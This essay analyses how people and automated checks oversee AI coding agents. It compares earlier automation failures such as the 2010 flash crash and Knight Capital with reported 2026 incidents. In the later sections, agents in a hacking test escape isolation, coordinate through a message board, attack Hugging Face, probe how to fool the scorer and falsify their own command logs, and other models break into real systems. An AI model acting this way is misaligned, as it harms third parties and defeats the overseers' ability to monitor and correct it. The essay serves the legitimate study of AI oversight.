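In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described how designers of industrial plants and aircraft automated jobs because they thought human operators were unreliable, but left those operators the tasks they could not work out how to automate. These were usually watching the machine and taking over when it failed.

Taking over is harder than the original job because it happens when the plant is behaving oddly and requires skills that fade without practice. Bainbridge noted that the first supervisors of an automated plant had often run it by hand and relied on that experience, which their successors would not have. She added that even a motivated person can pay attention for only about half an hour to a display on which almost nothing happens. And if a company installs a computer because it makes better and faster decisions than a person,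 the person cannot check those decisions as they happen, only judge whether they look acceptable. Finally, she argued that the most reliable automation may need the most spending on training, because its operators get the least practice.

Her point about lost practice probably applies to language models, though some of the best evidence comes from other kinds of AI. Chin and colleagues cite a study of endoscopists in which continuous use of AI contributed to a fall in their detection rate for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. A whole organisation can lose ability too. The payments company Klarna reported in 2024 that AI assistants were handling two-thirds of its customer service chats, and it cut its staff. It later admitted it had gone too far and began hiring again.

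Her point about taking over applies less well to a coding agent that works on a separate copy of a program. An operator at a chemical plant may have minutes to understand a fault while the process continues, but an engineer can pause the agent and read what it did without rushing.

Supervising a coding agent is boring in a different way from watching a gauge that doesn't move. The supervisor gets a steady stream of requests and finished work, nearly all of it harmless, and has to stay alert for the rare exception.

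### Reviewers at one software company

Programmers usually submit a change as a pull request, which a colleague reviews before it is merged into the program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

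To estimate the effect of AI, the researchers compared each developer's monthly output before and after they started using it. They subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose use of AI had stayed the same. Output rose by about 12 per cent when a developer started using AI and kept rising with use, reaching about one and a half times the earlier level in the main estimate. The whole company reached its target in the tenth month.

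The reviewers did not keep up with pull requests, which grew to 3.1 times their early 2025 level while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many to handle.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A review with a written comment by a person | 39% | 21% |
| A person's approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
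| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

For every 100 pull requests the company used to handle, it now had 310. On these percentages, the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99, and the number that a person commented on rose from 39 to about 65. Reviewers were therefore doing more real reviewing than before but still falling behind.

This had no obvious effect on quality. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-written changes with bug fixes than with new features. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they note that such measures miss security holes and code that will be hard to maintain. Developers don't undo a change if they haven't noticed its flaws. The review figures also describe a trend at one company, with no comparison group, so they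 can't show how much of the shift AI caused. The company was unusually enthusiastic about AI and set no limit on what its engineers could spend on it.

Evidence from open-source software is more mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined projects from 224 organisations that develop AI. People other than the author reviewed about 80 per cent of pull requests that showed no sign of AI, and this rate held steady. For those with traces of AI, the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific people accounted for most of it. Among "fleet operators", who apparently run many agents at once, the rate fell below 30 per cent, though others had reviewed only about half of their work even before agents were in use.

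*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source pull requests written with AI closed without any explicit review. Requests from people who owned little of the project's code got through faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members. This is worrying because an outsider is less likely to know what a change might break.

Careful review covers a smaller share of the work, but when people do review AI-written code, they may work harder at it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which reviewers went through 11.8 per cent more rounds for AI-generated code than for code written by people. A study by He and colleagues found no extra rounds, but about 9 per cent more comments and a 20 per cent longer wait between the first review and the merge.

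### What people approve

Coding agents can also ask for permission while they work. Until August 2026, Anthropic's agent Claude Code asked users by default before it ran a command or changed a file. According to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026), users approved 97 per cent of these requests. That rate alone proves little about how carefully users checked the requests, because most of the commands were harmless.

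Anthropic commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests, so attention faded much as Bainbridge would have expected. Few testers had what Chin and colleagues call the effective variety to refuse, though all had the intrinsic variety.

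Anthropic used these results to justify replacing the requests with an automatic check, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers were also working in a test environment. People may be more careful with their own company's data, but they would have to be much more careful to turn 13.6 per cent into a good result.

People are more selective about larger decisions. Users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude presents for approval. Some of those rejections are surely about taste rather than safety, but they show that users read the plans. A company with limited human attention probably uses it better by asking people to approve one plan than a hundred individual commands. The danger is that the agent may do something that was not in the plan.

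Experienced users supervise differently from new ones. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent. But the experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. (A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops.) Anthropic thinks experienced users have switched from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary.

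This reading is plausible, and it goes against the idea that people stop paying attention. But users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or corrections, or because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Users who interrupt for these reasons are steering the agent towards a better result, and they might not notice a dangerous command any more often than the testers did.

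### Longer tasks

The median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds, which is easy enough to follow. But the longest 0.1 per cent of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

Models can attempt much larger tasks than this suggests. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Anthropic cites a METR estimate of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5. By May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* listed an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, though METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current set of tasks.

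A task at a model's time horizon is hard to supervise. The supervisor receives two working days' worth of output at once, with an even chance that it is wrong. If checking takes a quarter as long as doing the work, she needs four hours for each 16-hour task and can check two a day. That ratio is made up, and the real one varies enormously. Sumner's test suite could check most of Bun with very little of his own time, whereas a lawyer checking a long legal opinion may need to redo much of the research.

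### Models that check models

In Anthropic's auto mode, a second language model reviews an agent's actions and blocks those that look dangerous. When it blocks an action, the agent tries another way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval.

Auto mode was shown the same 1,053 dangerous commands as the testers and blocked 937, or 89 per cent, including 800 that the testers approved. The testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, so adding their review to auto mode would have raised the total only to 943, or 89.6 per cent. If the two had made mistakes independently, the testers would have refused about 16 of the 116. The lower number suggests that the commands auto mode missed were also harder for people to recognise.

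Willison (2026), in a blog post also called *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, agrees that constant requests for approval don't keep people safe. But he notes that auto mode still missed 11 per cent, and he wants independent confirmation of Anthropic's broader claims about security. He doubts that any such check could stop an agent from following ordinary-looking instructions to install a malicious software package.

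An earlier test, reported in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, used 52 real actions in which Claude had gone further than its user wanted. The check missed 17 per cent of them, or about nine. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to tidy up a pull request has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic says the check is no substitute for careful human review when the stakes are high.

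That check ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, a smaller model than the Opus models it might supervise. Whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one depends largely on whether the stronger one is trying to evade it. *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) studied this with games in which one model tries to deceive or defeat an overseer. In one game, the stronger model hides a security hole in some code and the overseer has to find it. From how performance in each game changed with general ability, the paper estimated how often oversight would succeed if the stronger model were 400 Elo points ahead, a lead that would give a chess player about ten points out of eleven. Even with the best chain of intermediate overseers, each checking a somewhat stronger model, the estimated success rate was about 52 per cent in debates and 10 per cent for the hidden security holes.

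These estimates come from fitted curves and artificial games, but they are a reason not to rely on Anthropic's 89 per cent figure for every kind of threat. The commands in its experiment were plainly dangerous, and no model had tried to disguise them.

### What a judge needs to see

A judge is a model that assesses another model's output. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, tested judges against Ashby's theory, which distinguishes two kinds of regulator. An error-controlled regulator senses only the result of a disturbance, while a cause-controlled regulator senses the disturbance. For example, an ordinary thermostat reacts once the room is cold, but a cause-controlled one would also detect the open window. Ashby showed that error-controlled regulators can never be perfect, though cause-controlled ones could be in principle.

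Kumar and colleagues at the company Hosho argue that a judge that sees only the answer is of the first kind. In one of their examples, a user asked for the average cost of adding a second floor to a house. An assistant retrieved three passages and replied that they did not give enough information. A judge that saw only this reply found nothing wrong with it in three attempts. When the judge also saw the passages, it noticed that one gave a price range per square foot.

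The researchers used seven public collections of test cases and varied only what the judge could see. On one collection, where guessing would score 0.5, three judges with very different prices scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source material and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. On another collection, the judge found nearly as many errors with only the most relevant 11 per cent of the source as with all of it.

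This is good news for weaker judges, at least when they can spot errors by comparing the work with a source, but it is less encouraging for systems that revise their work automatically. In a test of following instructions, a model's first answers met 84 per cent of the requirements. After the model revised them using comments from a judge that could not see the instructions, they met only 70 per cent. When researchers told the model to revise without giving it any comments, the figure was 87 per cent. Adding an uninformed judge to such a loop could therefore produce worse work than adding no judge. This judge knew less than most real ones, since it saw none of the task, but a judge that saw the user's request without the detailed requirements lowered the score nearly as much.

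The experiments only partly support Ashby's theory. Kumar and colleagues wrote down 83 specific predictions before running the experiments. Of the 81 they could test, 50 got the direction of the effect right and 32 met the numerical standard they had set. The theory was useful for deciding what to vary, but much less useful for predicting how large the effects would be.

Giving a judge more information can also make it easier to fool. Anthropic hides the agent's own explanations from the check in auto mode, so that the agent can't talk it into approving something. It also hides the contents of files and web pages, which might contain instructions from an attacker. As a result, if an agent cancels job "abc123", the check cannot tell whether the agent looked up that number or invented it. Anthropic later gave the check selected facts about the agent's surroundings, such as whether a code repository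 was public. In tests with Apollo Research, this and other changes reduced the share of synthetic attacks the check missed from 12 to 7 per cent. Facts like these seem a good compromise, because they help the check predict what an action would do without exposing it to the agent's arguments.

### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The high-risk category includes systems for screening job applicants and assessing creditworthiness, but most coding agents would fall outside it. In proportion to the risk, the people who oversee a system must be able to:

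- understand its abilities and limits well enough to monitor it and notice when something is wrong
- remain aware that people tend to rely too much on automated output
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or to disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop it safely with a button or something similar.

For some systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with certain exceptions.

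These duties were to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026), they will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

The list covers three of the four conditions of control: a model of the system, observation and a means of acting. The requirement to stop the system safely also covers cases where an abrupt stop would do damage. But most of the items concern what overseers are able to do. Anthropic's testers were able to refuse the dangerous command, but 86 per cent approved it. Reminding people that they tend to trust machines too much may help a little, but it will not give a reviewer time to read twice as many applications.

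An employer could use Anthropic's method to test whether its oversight works. It could mix a few clearly wrong rejections into an AI system's real recommendations, count how many the recruiter overturns, and correct the rest before any applicant hears the result.

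## Do language model agents fail like earlier automation?

Planted mistakes can show whether a recruiter is paying attention, but someone has to think of them in advance, and real failures usually surprise the people in charge. Two failures on American stock markets, in 2010 and 2012, are a useful comparison with the agent incidents of 2026. People wrote the trading software, it acted faster than anyone could follow, and regulators later reconstructed the events almost minute by minute.

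### The market fall of 6 May 2010

In September 2010, the staffs of the two US market regulators, the CFTC and the SEC, jointly published *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*. It concerns the E-Mini, a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. On the afternoon of May 6, when prices were already falling, a fund manager used a program to sell a very large number of these contracts. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the program sold at a rate of 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

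The rule contains a feedback loop, even though a seller who never exceeds 9 per cent of the trading seems unlikely to overwhelm the market. If 20,000 contracts change hands in one minute, the program sells 1,800 in the next. If other traders then pass contracts back and forth among themselves and the volume doubles, the program sells 3,600, although nobody new wants to buy.

During the flash crash, high-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought the selling program's contracts for nine minutes and then sold aggressively for three. The extra volume made the program sell faster. For another minute and a half, the fast traders passed contracts to one another because too few longer-term investors were buying. According to PLANSPONSOR's *Regulators Release Flash Crash Probe Report*, the index fell by about 3 per cent in four minutes. By 2.45 the program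 had sold about 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes.

At 2.45 and 28 seconds an automatic check at the exchange paused trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. Afterwards the selling pressure eased, buyers returned and the price began to recover. CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, says the pause gave traders time to enter, change or cancel orders. CME has an interest in that account, but slides that the SEC and CFTC (2010) presented a few weeks after the crash also date the rebound from the pause. The selling program played no part in the recovery. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that it kept selling into the rising market until 2.51.

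The pause did not resolve a second shortage of buyers that was developing in individual shares, and the exchanges later cancelled nearly 21,000 trades as erroneous. According to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, an advisory committee thought the pause had worked well in May but might be too short if a big news event moved the market. That seems right, because five seconds can help when a price has fallen because buyers are briefly missing, but not when investors have learned that the companies are worth less.

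As far as the regulators' account shows, no program malfunctioned. The selling program followed its rule exactly. Leveson's approach covers this kind of accident, which a search for broken parts would miss.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, the trading firm that Sculley and colleagues mention, did have a broken part, and the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) explains how it got there.

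Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to various exchanges. The router still contained code for Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg had counted the shares it traded and stopped when the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked without it. The change did no harm for seven years because nothing used the Power Peg code.

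In July 2012 Knight replaced Power Peg with new code and reused the old setting that had switched Power Peg on. A technician copied the new code to only seven of the router's eight servers. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check. On 1 August, when customers' orders arrived with the setting switched on, seven servers handled them correctly. The eighth started Power Peg, which kept sending orders because its check for completed orders no longer worked.

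It processed 212 customer orders this way, producing 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. Knight was left with billions of dollars' worth of unintended stock positions and lost more than $460 million.

Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but nothing passed this on to the router. From 8.01 that morning, before the market opened at 9.30, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that named the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. When trading began, senior staff saw a huge position building up in an account with a limit of $2 million. The screen they were watching did not display the limit, and exceeding it did not stop any orders. Of the four conditions of control, Knight had a goal and several sources of observation, but it had not connected any of those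 sources to a means of acting.

The $2 million limit was a control in name only, because it could not block orders. If it had blocked them, as the payment cap on an invoice agent blocks payments, the loss would probably have been a small fraction of $460 million, and nobody would have needed to understand Power Peg first.

### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well two models could hack. It tested GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model that it had trained to be very persistent and never meant to release. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent has to break into a piece of software through a particular weakness and bring back a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to see the models' full abilities. The agents were supposed to have no contact with one another or the internet.

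Some tasks were impossible, which neither OpenAI nor the test's developers had intended. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model. Agents that could not solve their task looked for other ways to pass, and some found they could leave one another messages in an internal service that many of them shared. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts about 1,200 agents on the resulting message board. Between 8 and 13 July they posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

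The agents divided the work. One of them sent hundreds of assignments to others, which often delegated parts in turn. The agents developed conventions such as HOLD, VETO and STOP to avoid interfering with one another, though these sometimes failed and led to conflict. Some agents ran experiments that would probably ruin their own chance of passing but give the rest information. Recruiters looked for agents that were nearly out of time and pressed them to volunteer.

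OpenAI says the agents attacked Hugging Face to look for solutions to their tasks, while METR thinks they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Within hours of setting up the board, they had found a way to produce the right flags without doing the tasks. But from reading a paper about ExploitGym, they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained each flag and reject any they got by cheating. They were looking on Hugging Face for clues about how to get around this check. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never put the check in place, so the scorer would have accepted the flags the agents already had.

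METR's version fits the messages better, because many of the agents were already confident that their tasks were impossible and so had no proper solution to steal. Its evidence has limits, though. OpenAI set the scope of the inquiry and could remove confidential material, although METR says nothing important to its conclusions was removed, except where its report notes otherwise. The three investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises and more than a thousand very long transcripts to cover, so they left much of the reading to AI agents they describe as often unreliable.

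The agents' written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. They joined anyway, arguing that the research would be useful and that they should help their peers. Of the 533 agents on the board before the attack, more than 90 per cent soon took part. At least one refused because it judged the activity malicious.

Some agents also tampered with the record of their own actions. In at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts METR examined, an agent made it look as if it had run a different command from the one it actually ran. All the cases METR found were small tests, and the stated purpose was always to fool the automatic scorer, not people. OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the final logs that its graders and monitors see, but METR found altered outputs in the transcripts OpenAI gave it. This differs from Three Mile Island,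 where the control panel also gave a false picture but no part of the plant was trying to falsify it.

### Ten weeks of warnings

The agents' behaviour had begun in training, long before the attack. OpenAI's report gives these dates:

- 8 May: An agent that cannot reach a file it needs tries to use the shared service to get to the internet. It fails.
- 12–13 May: An agent leaves a note there asking for a missing file. Others find such notes and begin to write their own.
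- 26 May: Agents have reached the internet. At around this time an OpenAI team notices both the messages and some of the forbidden access.
- 27 June: A monitoring tool raises an alert. Staff trace the activity to ExploitGym and to the message board, but the on-call team advises that the run need not stop.
- 4–5 July: The agents overload the service. OpenAI finds that they have taken control of it, takes it offline and blocks the routes they used.
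- 7 July: Cyber tests resume. The next day agents create a new message board by a different method.
- 11–13 July: Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems.
- 16 July: Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was behind it.
- 19–20 July: A new alert leads OpenAI to the connection. It tells Hugging Face and starts to contain the agents.
- 21 July: OpenAI discloses its part publicly.

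Nine days passed between the start of the break-in and the day OpenAI connected it with its own agents. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the earlier signs as missed or not acted on, and both happened. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incidents did not recognize the significance of the message board in early July, although staff had identified it in June.

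OpenAI's response went well beyond ExploitGym. By 23 July it reported that it had shut down the work using that family of research models. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model behind most of the attack and of models derived from it. It also cut back the research systems' internet access and began rebuilding the compromised parts. The two reports came out on 26 August.

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to look back through its own tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found that its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic found the cases on 23 and 24 July, roughly three months after the earliest ones in April. It contacted the organisations on 27 July, and the two it reached had not noticed the break-ins.

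The models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open, so they reached real systems without escaping from anything. They treated those systems as part of the exercise. Claude Opus 4.7 continued even after recognising that its target was real. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems. It had considered that the internet might be real but rejected the idea, partly because the date on the machines was 2026, which it took as proof that they were staged. A newer research model realised its target was real and stopped. Anthropic finds this cautiously encouraging, but three models in three different situations cannot establish a trend.

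### How the cases compare

| | Market fall, 2010 | Knight Capital, 2012 | OpenAI agents, 2026 | Anthropic models, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A large sale tied to trading volume | New code missing from one server | Impossible tasks and a shared service | Internet access left open by mistake |
| Speed | Minutes | 45 minutes | About five days | About an hour for the malicious package |
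| Did each part work as designed? | Apparently | No, old code had lost its counter | No, isolation failed and agents left their task | No, the test network was misconfigured |
| Was the harmful action in the planned repertoire? | Yes, selling | Yes, sending orders, but far too many | Hacking was, but only of assigned targets; organising was not | Hacking was, but only of simulated targets |
| Who noticed? | The exchange's automatic check | Senior staff, at the opening | Hugging Face, then OpenAI a week later | Anthropic, about three months later |
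| What stopped it? | A five-second pause | Knight stopped the orders | Many runs ended, and Hugging Face cut off access | One model stopped itself; the package registry removed the malicious package |

The agents were far slower than the trading programs. Once they could run their own code at Hugging Face, they needed nearly 13 hours to gain administrator access across several groups of its computers, whereas Knight's router lost $460 million in about 45 minutes. OpenAI's people also had weeks to act on the earlier signs. Slow human reactions explain much of Knight's loss, but OpenAI's difficulty in July was recognising what the signs meant.

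In fairness, the alert of 27 June is easier to pick out in hindsight. OpenAI presumably gets many alerts that lead nowhere, and a test of hacking skills produces suspicious activity even when everything is going well. But the responders read this alert correctly and found the message board, and the run still continued.

The row on repertoire shows the clearest difference from earlier automation. The trading programs could do great damage, but only by buying and selling. An engineer could have listed everything Knight's router could do, including the harmful action, and capped that action in advance. A similar list for the agents would not have included appointing a coordinator or recruiting volunteers. ExploitGym's tasks required hacking, so the agents did not come up with that themselves, and the July events don't show that an agent paying invoices is likely to attack another company. But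 a developer who wants to limit an agent's harmful actions has to allow for some that nobody has listed.

The cases also differ in what a pause achieved. In 2010 a five-second pause was enough, because the shortage of buyers was temporary and people could use the time to reconsider. OpenAI in effect tried a much longer pause. It took the compromised service offline on 5 July, closed the routes that agents had used and restarted the tests two days later. The agents were communicating again within about a day. OpenAI could have used the pause to remove the causes, but it had removed only the routes. The agents' training had not changed, many of their tasks were still impossible, and some agents came from a model trained while the earlier message board existed.

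### Consistent and inconsistent errors

The coordinated attack fits poorly with a prediction published six months earlier. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) asked whether capable models will fail by steadily pursuing the wrong goal or by acting erratically, in ways that serve no goal. Many people who worry about AI fear the first kind of failure. The second would look more like an industrial accident.

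To measure this, they gave a model the same task many times, usually at least 30, and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average result is from the right one, and variance is how much its results differ from run to run. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilos too high has bias, while one that is sometimes three kilos over and sometimes three under has variance. Hägele and colleagues call variance's share of the total error "error-incoherence", which is 0 if the model makes the same mistakes every time and 1 if its mistakes average out completely.

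In coding tasks, they recorded which automatic tests a model's program passed. Suppose two agents each pass half of ten tests on average. The first passes the same five every time, so its error of 0.5 is all bias and its incoherence is 0. The second passes each test in half of its runs. Its error is also 0.5, but bias² and variance each contribute 0.25, so its incoherence is 0.5. An engineer could repair the first agent's program by working on five known faults, while running the second agent again might give a better result.

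The main finding of Hägele and colleagues was that errors became less consistent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This held for science questions, coding tasks and questions about safety, in Claude Sonnet 4 and several other models from 2025. Because harder questions take longer, they controlled for difficulty by comparing runs on the same question. The longer half of the runs was less consistent, with about the same accuracy.

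Larger models were not reliably more consistent. In one family of models, the larger ones were more consistent on easy questions but, if anything, less consistent on the hardest, though that result was noisy. Averaging several answers helped, because it reduces variance in proportion to the number of answers. But averaging cannot correct an action an agent has already taken, such as sending a payment. Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI systems will sometimes cause industrial accidents through unpredictable misbehaviour and are less likely to pursue a misaligned goal consistently.

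In July about 700 agents worked towards one goal for days. This does not refute the measurements, which concerned older models working alone on tasks with clear right answers. The incident also fits a caveat from Hägele and colleagues. They thought the reward in their own tasks was not seriously wrong, but warned that where developers reward the wrong thing, consistent error could come to dominate as models improve. OpenAI found such rewards in its training. One task required an agent to publish a post with a particular time on it, but the page had no way to set the time. The agent took control of the machine, changed the time and received a positive reward. Such behaviour became more common during at least one of the training runs that produced the research model.

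The measure is also limited because it compares whole runs with one another and ignores how consistently a model pursues one goal within a run. Suppose we score an agent only on whether it stays within its task, and it does so in a share *p* of its runs. On the measure used for coding, the error is 1 − *p*, bias² is (1 − *p*)² and variance is *p*(1 − *p*), so the incoherence is *p*. An agent that leaves its task in one run in ten therefore scores 0.9, which suggests high incoherence, even if it spends the whole of that run consistently pursuing a break-in.

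OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so the 700 attackers were at most a few per cent of them. The attack would score as almost entirely inconsistent if measured over all those runs, but as highly consistent if measured over the 533 agents already on the board, more than 90 per cent of which joined in. Both figures are correct, but the first is of little help to a company that wants to know whether its agents might organise an attack.

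The message board probably explains much of the gap between the two. In the experiments, each run was independent, so an odd idea in one run didn't spread to the others. On the board, an agent that happened to find something useful could post it, and hundreds of others would change what they were doing, so an accident in one run became a consistent error in many.

The agents also crashed their own machines, came into conflict over shared tools and spent days trying to defeat a check that apparently did not exist. By 13 July they had still not found the general method of cheating they were looking for. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the board when they had a harder task and reasoned for longer. Hägele and colleagues found more erratic errors under the same conditions. On this evidence, long and difficult tasks can make agents both more erratic and more likely to pursue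 the wrong goal together.

### What each position explains

Much of what happened in July fits the view that language models are one more step in a long series. Knight's staff had 97 emails and OpenAI's had an alert, but in both cases the machine kept running. Most of OpenAI's remedies are also old ones, such as tighter permissions, stronger isolation and several independent controls in place of one. But Narayanan and Kapoor expected owners to shut down a machine that broke rules in small matters long before it could break them in large ones. OpenAI's agents broke small rules from May onwards, and OpenAI kept running them. This was a research model in a laboratory, though, and a company might well have refused to buy it. The agents' inventiveness is the hardest part to reconcile with this view, because they got through the kind of limits it relies on.

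The view that language models differ in kind from earlier automation explains the agents' inventiveness much better. Nobody at OpenAI wrote an instruction to form a collective, and there was no equivalent of Power Peg to delete, so the company had to withdraw the whole model and its descendants. That view does little to explain why Anthropic's network was open to the internet, or why OpenAI's leaders did not know in July what their staff had found in June. Those were organisational failures, and they would have been just as serious with conventional software.

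The delays are the part most familiar to researchers who study the surrounding system. A service meant to supply software to isolated agents also connected them, which is one of Perrow's signs of interactive complexity. An analyst using Leveson's method might have asked what else the agents could do with the service. The method is weaker on the attack itself, because in July the agents added controllers and channels that no diagram of the control structure would have contained. Their training was part of the reason, and a study of the surrounding system would not have uncovered that.

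There is some evidence that language models are unusually easy to steer, in both good and bad directions. OpenAI later reran the hacking tests with the instructions and software that its customers' agents use, and the models' tendency to attack systems outside the task fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. These were OpenAI's own preliminary experiments, but nobody could have rerun Knight's morning of trading, or the market's afternoon, with one thing changed. The models had also been easy to steer badly. OpenAI's models learned to get around obstacles because training rewarded them for it, and Anthropic's models acted on a false statement in their instructions. On the message board, much of the steering came from other agents, whose messages worked as prompts that developers hadn't written and users hadn't seen.
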